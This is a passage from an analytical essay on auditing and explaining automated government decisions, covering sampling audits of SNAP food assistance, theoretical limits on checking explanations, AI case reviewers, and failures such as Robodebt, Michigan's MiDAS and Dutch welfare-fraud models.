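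Only ten of the 74 studies gave participants any feedback, and none varied it experimentally, so other differences between the studies may explain the result. Marusich and colleagues told participants after every answer whether they were right, and the explanations still didn't improve accuracy. But it's plausible that feedback helps, since people need to know when an explanation has misled them to learn how far to trust the next one.

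A caseworker who upholds a wrong refusal usually learns of the mistake only if the applicant appeals successfully, perhaps months later and to a different department. If nobody appeals, the mistake looks the same as a correct decision. An agency could give caseworkers better feedback by having experienced colleagues redo a sample of cases from scratch and sharing the results.

We therefore can't tell from the experiments what share of errors an official would catch, but they undermine the assumption that adding an explanation will increase that share. Anyone relying on that assumption for a particular office would need to test it there.

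### Ben Green's argument about human oversight

Many laws and policies address the risks of government algorithms by requiring human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials be free to override the algorithm, and some require meaningful human involvement. Green argued that research gives little reason to think people can do what these policies expect.

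He also argued that the policies can make matters worse. Suppose a legislature is reluctant to approve a fraud model that often accuses innocent people, but agrees after the agency promises that a caseworker will review every accusation. If caseworkers then miss most of the errors, the reviews protect few claimants, but the agency can use a model it might otherwise have had to abandon. When the errors come to light, the agency and the company that built the model can blame the caseworkers who approved the accusations.

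Explanations can strengthen this false reassurance. A caseworker who approved a wrong accusation after seeing a chart explaining the score seems more at fault than one who saw only the score, even if the chart gave her no practical way to discover the mistake.

Green proposes that, before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

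One objection is that the evidence on human reviewers is less bleak than Green's argument suggests. Most of the Dutch participants overrode a score that conflicted with other evidence, and the cadets' results are consistent with the idea that training helps. Reviewers can also help in ways these experiments don't measure. A caseworker can listen to a mother who missed an appointment and accept a letter from the hospital, while a model trained on past cases may have no way to consider her explanation or the letter.

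Another objection is that imperfect oversight may be better than none. If an agency is going to use the fraud model anyway, a caseworker who catches a quarter of the false accusations spares those claimants a great deal of trouble, as long as she doesn't make many new mistakes. Green's argument is strongest when people accept the model because they were promised oversight. The disagreement is therefore partly about what the agency would have done without that promise, which is hard to establish and varies from case to case.

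Neither objection removes the need for evidence that a particular arrangement works. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, consider how an auditor might test compliance with the oversight article of the EU's AI Act. The auditor could use a checklist to confirm that the reviewer has been trained, has been told about automation bias, and has a stop button. An agency could meet every item on the list even if its reviewers never caught an error. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards "virtually any implementation could be considered compliant".

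Measuring how many errors reviewers find takes time and expertise in running experiments, and the results may not apply to another office or to the next version of the model. But a basic test can be simple. An agency could put refusals it knows to be wrong into its caseworkers' normal workload, attach explanations to a random half of them, and count how many the caseworkers overturn in each half. It would also need to include correct refusals, to see whether the explanations led caseworkers to overturn those too.

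## How many decisions and explanations can be audited

Planting known errors in the workload tests the caseworkers in one office, but an agency that makes 5 million decisions a year also has to find out how many were wrong and whether the explanations it sent were true. The third objection to relying on explanations is that nobody can check that many. Whether this is true depends on the kind of check. Reading every explanation is possible but expensive, and measuring how often the decisions are wrong is fairly cheap. It can be impossible for outsiders to test whether an explanation describes the model truthfully, depending on how many people each explanation covers.

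### Reading and rechecking everything

If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each explanation, 5 million explanations take about 833,000 hours. A full-time reviewer might spend 1,600 hours a year on files, so the agency would need 521 reviewers, which a large department could hire.

But they would not find many wrong decisions. In the food assistance example, a reviewer would notice on her first day that the charts give income no weight, and would learn little from the millions of charts that remained. To find out which refusals were wrong, she would have to redo the decisions from the payslips and other evidence, since A and B have the same chart. At three hours each, 5 million full rechecks would take 9,375 reviewers.

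Three hours is a realistic time for rechecking a refusal. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) oversees SNAP, the national food assistance programme, which the states run. USDA's *FNS-245 SNAP Negative Case Action Review Schedule* (2026) estimates that 38,303 reviews of refusals, terminations and suspensions take about 121,600 hours, or 3.2 hours each. Reviews of households that receive benefits take longer. The estimates in USDA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) add up to 8.4 hours of state staff time per household: three to read the case record, three and a half for a field investigation, and the rest to interview the household and analyse discrepancies. At 8.4 hours each, 5 million rechecks would take 26,250 reviewers.

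Reading explanations and rechecking decisions could easily use up the staff time that automation saves. According to USDA's *0584-0064 Burden Narrative*, state staff spend about 19 minutes reviewing an initial SNAP application. A model that did this for 5 million applications would save the work of about 990 people. Reading the explanations would take more than half of the time saved, and spending three hours rechecking each decision would take more than nine times the time saved. The saving would be larger if the model also replaced other steps, such as interviews, but an agency that buys a model to reduce its workload is unlikely to recheck every decision.

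### What a random sample can establish

The agency can estimate how often its decisions are wrong by rechecking a random sample of them. Suppose it rechecks 299 and finds no errors. If 1% of all its decisions were wrong, the chance of drawing 299 correct ones would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. The agency can therefore say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 1%. The calculation is almost the same for 50,000 decisions as for 5 million, because the precision depends almost entirely on the sample size.

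Most agencies will find some errors and want to estimate the rate. The number of cases they need is roughly

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

where p is the error rate, m is the margin of error, and 1.96 is the value that gives 95% confidence. To estimate a rate of 5% to within half a percentage point, the agency needs about 7,300 cases. At three hours each, that is a year's work for 14 reviewers. Halving the margin would take four times as many.

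The sample gives good evidence about the system but does little for the people the system has wronged. If 5% of 5 million decisions are wrong, 250,000 people have received a wrong decision. The sample finds about 365 of them. The agency can correct those cases, but it doesn't know who the other roughly 249,600 people are.

A sample can also miss serious problems in a small group. Suppose 0.1% of applicants, or 5,000 people, are seasonal workers whose pay arrives in irregular lump sums. About seven of them will be in the sample. Even if the agency decided all seven cases correctly, the error rate for the group could be as high as 35%. If the agency got all 5,000 cases wrong, the overall error rate would rise by only 0.1 percentage points, well within the margin of error.

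The agency could draw 299 extra cases from this group, which would take one reviewer a little over half a year. Doing the same for 100 such groups would take 56 reviewers. But the agency has to know which groups to check, and nobody may have thought of seasonal workers. Complaints are a better way to find a problem that nobody suspects. An explanation that shows an applicant what income the agency has on file can help her complain.

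### Quality control in American food assistance

Writing for Brookings, Coyle observed that governments do surprisingly little systematic monitoring of how policies turn out, despite plenty of guidance on how to do it. SNAP is an exception. The eCFR's *§ 275.11 Sampling* requires each state to draw one random sample from the households that receive benefits and another from its refusals, terminations and suspensions. A large state must review at least 2,400 households a year, or 1,020 if it promises not to dispute the results over the sample size. It must also review at least 800 negative decisions, or 680 with the same promise. A state may not replace a difficult case with an easier one.

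Reviewers interview households and verify their circumstances from several sources. USDA's *SNAP Quality Control* puts the total at about 50,000 cases a year, and federal staff review about half of them a second time. When a state finds an error, it must repay the household or recover the excess. Based on USDA's estimates of hours, the state reviews of both samples need about 320 full-time staff. That is fewer than the 521 needed to read the explanations for 5 million decisions, and these reviewers find out whether the decisions were right.

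The findings can cost states money. USDA (2026) announced in June that the national payment error rate for the 2025 fiscal year was 10.62%, or $10.1 billion in overpayments and underpayments. States with a rate of 6% or more will have to pay 5%, 10% or 15% of the cost of benefits, in most cases from as early as October 2027, and must submit a plan for correcting the causes. This is accountability in Bovens's sense, since USDA examines the states' conduct, judges it and can impose a cost, and it can do all this without an explanation of how a computer reached any particular result.

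The rate measures the share of benefit money paid in error, so a few large mistakes can outweigh many small ones, according to *What to Know About the SNAP Payment Error Rate* (2026) by APHSA, the association of state human services agencies. It does not mean that one household in ten gets the wrong amount. The rate also leaves out small errors, with a cut-off of $57 a month in the 2025 fiscal year, according to USDA's *Quality Control (QC) Error Tolerance Threshold for Fiscal Year (FY) 2026* (2025). And a reviewer can count a caseworker's decision as an error months later, when more evidence is available, even if it was correct on the evidence she had.

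State error rates are also imprecise. If the rate were a simple share of cases, a sample of 1,020 would measure a rate of 10% to within about 1.8 percentage points. The real margin differs because the rate depends on amounts of money, but it is unlikely to be much smaller. Michigan's rise from 9.53% in 2024 to 9.89% in 2025, reported in *Michigan spends $37.5M to lower SNAP payment error rate* (McClallen, 2026), could easily be chance. For a state close to 6%, chance could determine whether it pays 5% of its benefits bill or nothing.

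If applicant A lived in such a state, refusing her application would not affect the payment error rate, because that rate covers only households that received benefits. A separate measure, the case and procedural error rate, covers refusals. In the 2024 fiscal year it was 43.81% nationally and ranged from 7.07% in South Dakota to 82.30% in Georgia, according to USDA's *Case and Procedural Error Rates (CAPER) Fiscal Year 2024* (2025).

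These figures include late decisions and faulty letters as well as wrong refusals. USDA's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* gives a breakdown for 2023, when the national rate was 44.5%. In 17% of the cases, the decision was inaccurate. In 18%, the notice to the household was inaccurate, and in 15% it was not specific, clear or understandable. Officials can therefore use samples to measure the quality of explanations as well as decisions. The figures also show how often existing offices fail to give people a clear and correct reason, whether or not they use a machine-learned model.

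Both samples leave out households under investigation for deliberate violations. If a fraud model flagged a SNAP household and the state opened an investigation, the household would drop out of quality control when an error could harm it most. A state would need a separate sample of flagged households to measure how often its fraud model wrongly flags people.

### Testing explanations without access to the model

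A refused applicant may doubt that her explanation describes the model truthfully. If the agency won't let anyone run the model, a charity could collect thousands of letters and check whether they contradict one another. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg worked out how many letters it would need. Their auditor receives only the files of randomly chosen people and the decision and explanation each person got.

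They treat an explanation of a person's case x as a simple rule g that is supposed to match the model f within a local region R, meaning a set of similar cases. The explanation's local loss is the share of people in the region for whom the rule gives the wrong answer:

L(x) = Pr(g(x′) ≠ f(x′), given that x′ is in R)

The auditor chooses a threshold γ for an unacceptable local loss. The auditor wants to estimate the explainability loss, which is the share of all people whose explanations have a local loss of γ or more. The locality, λ, is the share of the population in the smallest region that any explanation uses.

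Suppose A's letter says that the agency refuses applicants with two or more earlier claims. Half of all applicants are in this region, so about 50 of 100 letters will concern them. If the agency paid five of those 50 applicants, the local loss is about 10%. With γ at 5%, A's explanation fails the test.

Suppose the rule in her letter applies only to people aged 34 with exactly three earlier claims, four months at their address and an income within $10 of hers, and that one applicant in a million fits this description. A charity with 10,000 letters will almost certainly find nobody else the rule covers, so no other letter would contradict the rule even if the agency had invented it.

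Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that small regions cause this problem whatever method the auditor uses. For any method and any locality λ, there is a model and a set of explanations for which the auditor gets a wrong estimate at least a third of the time if it has no more than this many letters:

1 / (2592 × λ^(1 − 8ε))

Here ε is the larger of two tolerances, ε₁ for the threshold γ and ε₂ for the estimated share of bad explanations. When ε is small, halving the size of the smallest region nearly doubles this number.

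They also prove an upper bound, which is a number of letters that is always enough. The auditor splits the letters in two and uses the people in one half to test the explanations in the other. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it needs about

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

letters. With γ and ε₁ at 10% and ε₂ at 2%, this comes to 22,500 if every region contains at least half the population. If the smallest region contains one person in 1,000, it comes to about 10 million, which is two years of decisions for our agency.

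Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg illustrate how small regions can become with an imagined set of cases lying on three spheres, one inside another. The model gives one answer on the middle sphere and the opposite answer on the other two. A LIME-style explanation draws a flat boundary near one case, but because the spheres are curved, a flat boundary can separate them only over a very small patch. For a case on the outer sphere, either the explanation is wrong for at least a sixth of its region, or the region contains at most a fraction 3^(1 − d) of all cases, where d is the number of inputs.

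| Inputs | Largest share of cases in the region | Expected number among 5 million letters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 3 | 1.7 million |
| 5 | 1 in 81 | 62,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 19,683 | 254 |
| 20 | 1 in 1.16 billion | 0.004 |

With ten inputs, a charity that somehow obtained every letter could still check the explanation, but with 20 inputs, its chance of finding even one other person in the region would be about one in 230.

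Government data are not arranged in spheres like these, with tiny gaps chosen to suit the number of inputs. The lower bound is also a worst-case result. It shows that some model and some set of explanations will defeat the auditor, but a particular agency's may be much easier to check. The constant in the formula is small as well. For a locality of one in 1.16 billion and ε at 1%, the proof rules out a reliable audit only up to about 84,000 letters, whereas the upper bound, with the looser tolerances used above, is about 12 trillion. The theorems don't settle whether an audit would work between those two figures.

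The theory doesn't cover SHAP, which has no such regions. The search for an anchor favours large regions, so Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider anchors auditable for tables with few inputs, a description that fits some benefit systems fairly well. The lower bound also assumes that every case has at least one input that varies continuously, as income roughly does.

Later theory supports the negative result for anchors. *Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2026) examines how many cases it takes to estimate the average decision in each person's region. The number depends partly on the size of the largest group in which no one is in another person's region. If an agency's explanations cover many small, separate regions, this group is large, and the auditor needs a correspondingly large sample.

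An auditor who can run the model has a much easier job. She can invent 299 files inside A's region, however small it is, and compare the model's answers with the rule. If every answer matches, she can say with 95% confidence that the rule is wrong for less than 1% of files like those she invented. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore favour a third-party auditor with more access than the public has. But Bressan and colleagues prove that the averages can be hard to learn even for someone who knows the model completely, because the averages depend on which people are actually in each region. The auditor should also have the agency's records, or she may test the rule on combinations of age, income and address that no applicant has.

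Cryptography can provide a different kind of check when an agency keeps its model secret. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) has the organisation publish a code that commits it to one model without revealing the model's weights. Each explanation comes with a mathematical proof that the organisation calculated it with LIME from the committed model, using fixed settings. The recipient supplies part of the random number that determines the altered copies LIME uses, so the organisation can't rerun LIME until it gets a convenient result.

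For standard LIME on small neural networks, creating a proof took at most 1.5 minutes on a large server, and checking one took 0.12 seconds. At those speeds, about 14 servers running all year could produce proofs for 5 million decisions, and one machine could check them all in a week. The proofs would stop an agency from using one model for its decisions and another for its explanations, but they would not show that the LIME formula fits the model well or that a decision was lawful.

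### Whether automation makes oversight easier

It may be fairer to compare automated decisions with those of the offices that a model replaces than with an ideal in which somebody checks everything. Suppose 2,000 caseworkers make 2,500 decisions each. Measuring their overall error rate takes 7,300 rechecks, the same as for a model, but that average can hide a few caseworkers who are often wrong. To measure each caseworker's error rate to within half a point, the agency would have to recheck about 1,860 of their 2,500 cases, or 3.7 million in all. If one model makes all the decisions, the agency doesn't need these extra rechecks because there are no individual caseworkers to assess.

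A program is also easier to correct than caseworkers are. If the agency has entered the income limit as $1,800 instead of $2,082, changing one number fixes the error in every future decision. The agency can then run last year's files through the corrected program and list everyone whose result changes. The sample of 7,300 would have included only a few of these people. Retraining 2,000 caseworkers takes much longer, and they could not decide last year's cases again exactly as they did before.

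*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* builds a legal proposal on this advantage. It argues that governments have long had to choose between capability and accountability, because more expert administration is harder for courts and the public to understand. AI could ease the conflict by letting overseers query large records with little effort. Agencies would keep a dossier on each system's purpose, testing and versions, and an update that amounted to changing the rule would require new procedure. Under "deference to audit", courts would check whether the agency had audited its system to a set standard instead of trusting its expertise. Since an agency can reuse one evaluation for many decisions, the work of oversight would grow more slowly than the number of decisions.

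The saving depends on the system staying the same. If the agency updates its model every month and each update could change the error rate, it would need twelve samples of 7,300 cases each, which would take 164 reviewers instead of 14. One evaluation also can't cover different systems, and the article reports that US federal agencies listed 445 high-impact uses of AI in their 2025 inventory.

A shared model also spreads a fault to everyone until somebody finds it. Rerunning old files reveals only faults in the program. If an employer reported A's pay twice, the corrected program will read the same inflated income and refuse her again. A court that deferred to an audit would not help her either if it accepted the refusal because the system is right 99% of the time. Courts could reasonably defer to an audit on whether an agency may use a model, but an applicant with a payslip should still be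 able to prove that the decision in her case was wrong.

### AI as the reviewer

A second AI system could also check the decisions. If it examined all 5 million, caught 90% of the 250,000 wrong ones and mistakenly flagged 5% of the right ones, it would flag 462,500 cases, of which 225,000 would be wrong. Rechecking only these cases would take 867 people instead of 9,375, and would correct hundreds of times as many decisions as the random sample. The system's value depends heavily on how often it raises false alarms. If it flagged 20% of the right decisions, the rechecks would take about 2,200 people.

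American states are already using AI to review SNAP cases, partly because of the new financial penalties. APHSA's *State Strategies to Improve SNAP Payment Accuracy* reports that a substantial majority of states responding to a survey were exploring automation or AI for tasks including quality control and case review. Michigan's MiCARA system checks cases for errors and inconsistencies before an eligibility specialist approves them. An official told state senators that the department could review relatively few cases by hand but would now be able to "scan every single case", States Newsroom reports in *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026).

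MiCARA carried out 17,500 reviews in three months and identified $150,000 in potential payment errors, according to Blake in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. At that pace it would do about 70,000 reviews a year, while APHSA puts the number for a typical state's official quality control at around 1,000. But Michigan has not disclosed how often MiCARA flags a case incorrectly, so nobody outside the department can tell how much of the $150,000 was real error or how much staff time went on false alarms.

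The American Civil Liberties Union of Michigan has asked the state for evidence that the system works, including on complicated applications and those from people who speak English as a second language, as Michigan Public reports in *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026). The request is sensible because a good overall result could hide a high error rate in either group. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that advocates elsewhere see little evidence of safeguards.

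To measure how accurate its AI reviewer is, a state needs people to recheck random samples of both the cases it flagged and the cases it passed. The flagged cases show how many alarms were false, and the passed cases show what the reviewer missed. The passed cases are easier to neglect because they seem fine. In the example above, the reviewer would pass about 4.5 million decisions, of which 25,000, or 0.55%, would be wrong. Estimating that share to within 0.1 percentage points would take about 21,000 full rechecks, or the work of 40 people. That is more than a basic error estimate needs but far less than rechecking every decision.

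States also use predictive models to choose which files people should review. U.S. Digital Response's *Is This Working?* recommends this, and it makes sense when staff are scarce, because reviewers find more errors per hour. But a model trained on errors reviewers have already found will tend to select files with the same kinds of error. Only a random sample gives other kinds of error a known chance of being found.

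The two systems may also make the same mistakes. If each is wrong in 5% of cases for unrelated reasons, both will be wrong in only 0.25% of cases. But if both rely on the same payroll record, they will both put A's income at $2,190, and their agreement adds nothing to the evidence against her. SNAP's human reviewers have a better chance of finding the duplicate payment because they interview the household and consult other sources. An AI reviewer that reads only the file can't do either, however well it reasons.

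An audit's findings also depend on what the reviewer looks for. Michigan's official told the senators that the tool could target cases likely to contain payment errors and those "most likely for fraud", although most SNAP errors are unintentional. Only payments count towards the rate that triggers the new penalties, so a state has a financial reason to look for people it overpays and little reason to look for people like A. An AI reviewer designed to lower that rate could succeed without ever examining a refusal. A finance expert whom Blake quotes points out that a state could improve its numbers while an eligible family goes without food money.

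Human reviewers need checking too. In fiscal year 2017, three state agencies settled with the Department of Justice over accusations that they had falsified quality control data and unlawfully obtained federal bonuses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Errors and Fraud in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)*. The new penalties give states a stronger reason to report low error rates. As a safeguard, the federal government, whose interests differ from the states', rechecks a sample of state reviews. The regulations in the eCFR set a target of 400 rechecks for a large state that uses the smaller sample.

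The same arrangement could work for an AI reviewer. The people who recheck its samples should be independent of both the agency that benefits from a low error rate and the company that sold the system. They should draw the cases themselves and be able to contact applicants as well as read files. If the agency or its software chose the cases, 299 correct decisions in a row would prove very little.

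## What failures of government systems show about explanations

Most of the examples so far involve imaginary claimants and agencies. Courts, auditors, inquiries and journalists have documented failures of real systems in enough detail to ask what an explanation would have revealed.

### Robodebt: simple arithmetic that broke the law

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system known as Robodebt to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. The Department of Human Services took the income a person's employer had reported to the tax office, divided it evenly among the fortnights of the employment period, and compared the result with what the person had declared. If the averaged income was too high for the benefit they had received, and they didn't provide better evidence, the system raised a debt.

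Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefits for the next 13, correctly declaring no income. If her employer lists the whole year as her period of employment, the system spreads her A$13,000 over 26 fortnights and counts A$500 as her income in each. It then bills her for some of the benefits she received while out of work. She owes nothing, because Australian law bases these benefits on actual income in each fortnight.

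The Federal Court judge Murphy (2021) approved the settlement of a class action in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*. He put the government's unlawful demands at A$1.763 billion or more, made against about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,070 each. The government had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

There is no reliable figure for how many of the amounts were wrong. About 20% of the people DHS contacted turned out to have no debt. In *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, Richard Glenn (2017), refused to call this an error rate because the first letter only asked people to explain a discrepancy. DHS told him it had not modelled how often it overstated or understated debts. DHS had demanded a total of A$16,211 from five people whose complaints he described, and cut this to A$1,210 after reassessing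 their debts. People with large errors are more likely to complain, so these five cases don't show what happened to everyone else.

Usually no official approved a debt. Under the older process, staff investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year and could ask employers for pay records. DHS planned 783,000 interventions for 2016–17 and left claimants to find the evidence, sometimes from employers that had closed. Human review didn't always help the people who got it. One woman, whom Glenn calls Ms H, had left a job in November 2010, but a compliance officer wrongly decided she had worked there all year. A debt collector then demanded A$5,874.53, although she turned out to owe nothing.

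Lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for benefits policy, understood the calculation before the scheme began, and warned in 2014 that averaging might conflict with the legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 didn't mention averaging and falsely claimed that the method of assessing income would stay the same, according to the official inquiry's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme* calls the scheme opaque, because it took parliamentary hearings, lawsuits and a royal commission to establish the details. The scheme was opaque to outsiders because of secrecy, not because the program was complex.

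Glenn had access to the program's business rules and knew about the averaging. He warned that it could overstate the debts of people with irregular earnings, but still concluded that the debts were accurate on the information DHS had and that the rules reflected the law. He also recommended that DHS explain more clearly that it might average people's income. This would have described the calculation better to the people affected, but the calculation would still have been unlawful. Ministers and officials later cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

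Officials had also deceived the Ombudsman by telling him, falsely, that DHS had changed the process after the 2014 advice in a way that met the lawyers' concerns. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Serena Wilson, an official, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It made a similar finding against Mark Withnell for misleading DSS staff who were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and cleared four other people of corruption. The deception concerned legal advice and the history of the scheme, so an explanation of any particular debt would not have exposed it.

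Some people challenged their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal and won because averaging alone could not prove what they had earned. DHS corrected those cases but kept averaging other people's income, which was easier because the tribunal didn't publish the decisions. Busuioc compares individual challenges to fire alarms, which assumes that the agency will respond to the alarm. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended publishing significant decisions of this kind and creating a system to bring them to senior officials' attention.

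It took court cases to end the averaging. Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019) describes how DHS wrote to an old address for Deanna Amato, a government worker, then raised a debt of A$2,754 against her and seized her tax refund. After she sued, DHS recalculated the debt as A$1.48, according to The New Daily's *Centrelink clears robo-debt in legal case* (2019). DHS had cleared another woman's debt in the same way, hoping to end her case without a ruling. But in September 2019 the government's chief legal adviser warned that averaged income could not establish a debt by itself, and in November the government agreed to a court declaration to that effect in Amato's case.

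The government later refunded or cancelled the debts. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation in June 2026, and the first payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027. SBS reports that about 125,000 people had registered for a share.

A better debt notice could have helped much earlier. The notices didn't explain the calculation, and UTS (2023) points out that people therefore couldn't tell whether a debt was wrong or unlawful. Each notice could have listed the income a person declared for each fortnight beside the income the system assumed. The woman in the example would then have seen A$0 next to A$500 thirteen times, and could have spotted the mistake without knowing any law. A lawyer who compared the same list with the legislation would have found the fault in the whole scheme.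 DHS didn't need explainable AI to produce this list, because the program only did arithmetic.

Even so, some people would have needed more than a letter. Ms D, another of Glenn's complainants, had payslips and a diary of her hours, and she suspected that DHS had averaged her income. Staff reduced her debt from A$2,203.24 to A$332.21. DHS maintained that it had explained the decision adequately, but she still didn't understand why the amount had changed.

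### MiDAS: false accusations that nobody checked

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide, without human supervision, whether people had committed fraud, and it took money from people's pay and other assets. The agency had financial reasons to look for fraud. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) notes that it had owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, after the recession.

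The 93% error rate often quoted for MiDAS comes from an internal state review of more than 20,000 fraud claims, according to Bridge Michigan. The Associated Press (2017) specifies that it applies to cases the computer decided. The figure is the share of those fraud accusations that were wrong, and does not cover the many claims in which the system found no fraud. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* reports that the state had by then confirmed that more than 20,000 of about 50,000 findings were false, and was still reviewing others. The state has acknowledged that the system accused about 40,000 people, according to a report in the AI Incident Database.

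The state auditor had already found in 2016 that fraud findings survived only 8% of appeals. This is weaker evidence than the 93% figure, because innocent people have more reason to appeal.

Missing data seems to have been part of the cause. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records suggesting that a fault in importing data led the system to accuse people on incomplete information. A feature importance chart might not have revealed this, because it would have shown only how much each input the system did have contributed to the result. A list of the records behind each accusation would have been more useful, since a claimant could have noticed that one was missing.

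The agency could have found the problem without either. If 93% of accusations were wrong, an employee who spent a few days rechecking 20 of them at random would expect to find about 19 false ones. That would have given the agency ample reason to stop accusing people until it found the cause, although the check would not have identified the faulty import.

The accused, by contrast, needed an explanation so that they could appeal. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that in April 2016 the auditor found the agency had not given people proper notice in 2014, so they couldn't appeal in time. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) adds that the auditor wanted the agency to tell people more clearly why it was accusing them. Bridge Michigan describes Jason Doss,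 one of many workers who said nobody had told them exactly what they had done wrong. The agency had taken more than $14,000 from his pay and claimed he still owed nearly $70,000, mostly in penalties.

Claimants sued in 2015, alleging that the state had taken their money without due process, the fair treatment the law requires before the state takes someone's property. In 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that they could receive compensation, and the state agreed to pay $20 million (Michigan Public, 2022). Only people who first lost money on or after 9 March 2015 qualified. The lawyers listed about 8,100 people, roughly a fifth of those accused through MiDAS.

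### Three Dutch models that discriminated

Robodebt and MiDAS show how badly an agency can treat people when it gives them no usable reasons. The city of Amsterdam set out to build a model that would avoid such problems.

Smart Check was meant to identify applications for social assistance that needed further investigation. According to the Dutch government's algorithm register, the city trained it on past cases, using 15 pieces of information about each applicant, and an employee examined the applications it flagged. *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, by the futurist and speaker Mark, identifies the model as an "explainable boosting machine", a modern additive model that an expert can read directly. Mark also describes the 15 inputs as non-sensitive, meaning that they didn't directly record characteristics such as nationality.

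The city tested the model for bias anyway. Early tests showed that it wrongly singled out migrants and men more often, and the city tried to correct this by giving some past cases more weight in training. It then tried the model on real applications. Some biases remained and a new one appeared, against women, and the city dropped the system, according to a Rainforest Journalism Fund summary of an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. No court had found Smart Check unlawful; the city ended it because it failed the city's own test of fairness and effectiveness.

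A chart for an individual applicant would not have shown the bias, because sex and nationality were not inputs. Reading the entire model would not have been enough either, because how often a model wrongly flags women depends on which women apply and their circumstances, as well as on the formula. The city found the remaining bias during the pilot by comparing results for different groups, an outcome audit it could also have run on a black box.

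Making the model readable may still have had some value, because outsiders can examine a readable model more easily. The city gave the journalists several versions of the model, along with data from the pilot, but an agency can also release a black-box model and its results.

By contrast, an explanation could have directly exposed the problem with Rotterdam's model for predicting welfare fraud. Limited Dutch raised a person's fraud score, and a social worker's impression that someone was shy could raise it too, according to Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023). People did not know whether the model had flagged them, or why, but they could face intrusive investigations and lose their benefits. A claimant who learned that her poor Dutch had raised her score would have had an obvious complaint to take to a lawyer or a journalist.

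van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, argue that anyone who scrutinised the model's categories could have identified its biases before the city used it. They made this argument after journalists at Lighthouse Reports had exposed them, when it was easier to know where to look. A list of inputs would also have shown only that the model considered language skills. To learn that weak Dutch raised the score, an outsider would have needed the model, an explanation or a set of test cases.

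The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a clearer example, because the suspect input was nationality itself. The tax authority's risk model treated a lack of Dutch nationality as a risk indicator, which the Dutch data protection authority found unlawful and discriminatory in 2020. A truthful explanation that mentioned nationality would have given any parent who received it strong evidence. But it would not have dealt with the rest of the scandal, which included demands that parents repay entire benefits over small mistakes.

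### A British tool that asks for reasons only when officials disagree

Britain's Home Office has used a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) since 2019–20. It recommends what to do next in a case, such as taking steps to remove the person from the country or reviewing their immigration bail conditions. An official accepts or rejects each recommendation.

The campaign group Privacy International, which published *Automating the hostile environment*, obtained training materials for the tool, which show that officials must give an explanation if they reject a recommendation but not if they accept it. EIN, a British immigration law information service, says the explanation is written and accompanied by tick boxes. An official can therefore finish sooner by accepting a recommendation.

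The record is also missing in the cases where a court might need it most. The file contains an official's reasons for rejecting a recommendation to remove someone, but that person has nothing to complain about. When the official accepts the recommendation, this step leaves no evidence that she considered the person's circumstances. The Home Office may still have to give reasons for a later decision to remove that person, but those may not mention the tool or how carefully the official reviewed its recommendation.

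In a statement quoted by the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, the Home Office defends the system, saying that IPIC applies business rules and was not trained on data, and that staff have no targets for accepting or rejecting its recommendations. EIN considers the tool far more complex and opaque than the Home Office suggests. Publishing the rules would help settle the disagreement, but would not show how carefully officials review the recommendations.

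In August 2025, Privacy International complained to the ICO. *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* alleges that people don't get adequate human review or enough information to challenge the tool's use of their data. Computer Weekly reports that the complaint describes features of the interface as "design nudges" towards acceptance.

These are a campaign group's allegations, and they do not establish how many recommendations officials wrongly accept. A high acceptance rate would not prove deference, because the recommendations might be good. To find out, the Home Office could require officials to give a short reason for either accepting or rejecting each recommendation in a random half of cases. Independent reviewers could then judge which recommendations officials should have rejected, and the Home Office could compare the two halves.

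### Visa revocations without grounds or a forum

In March 2025, the US State Department began a programme called "Catch and Revoke". According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported State Department plans to use AI to revoke visas*, the department planned to use AI to review foreign students' social media accounts, and to cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas or other designated terrorist groups. Officials also planned to search government databases, news reports and lawsuits.

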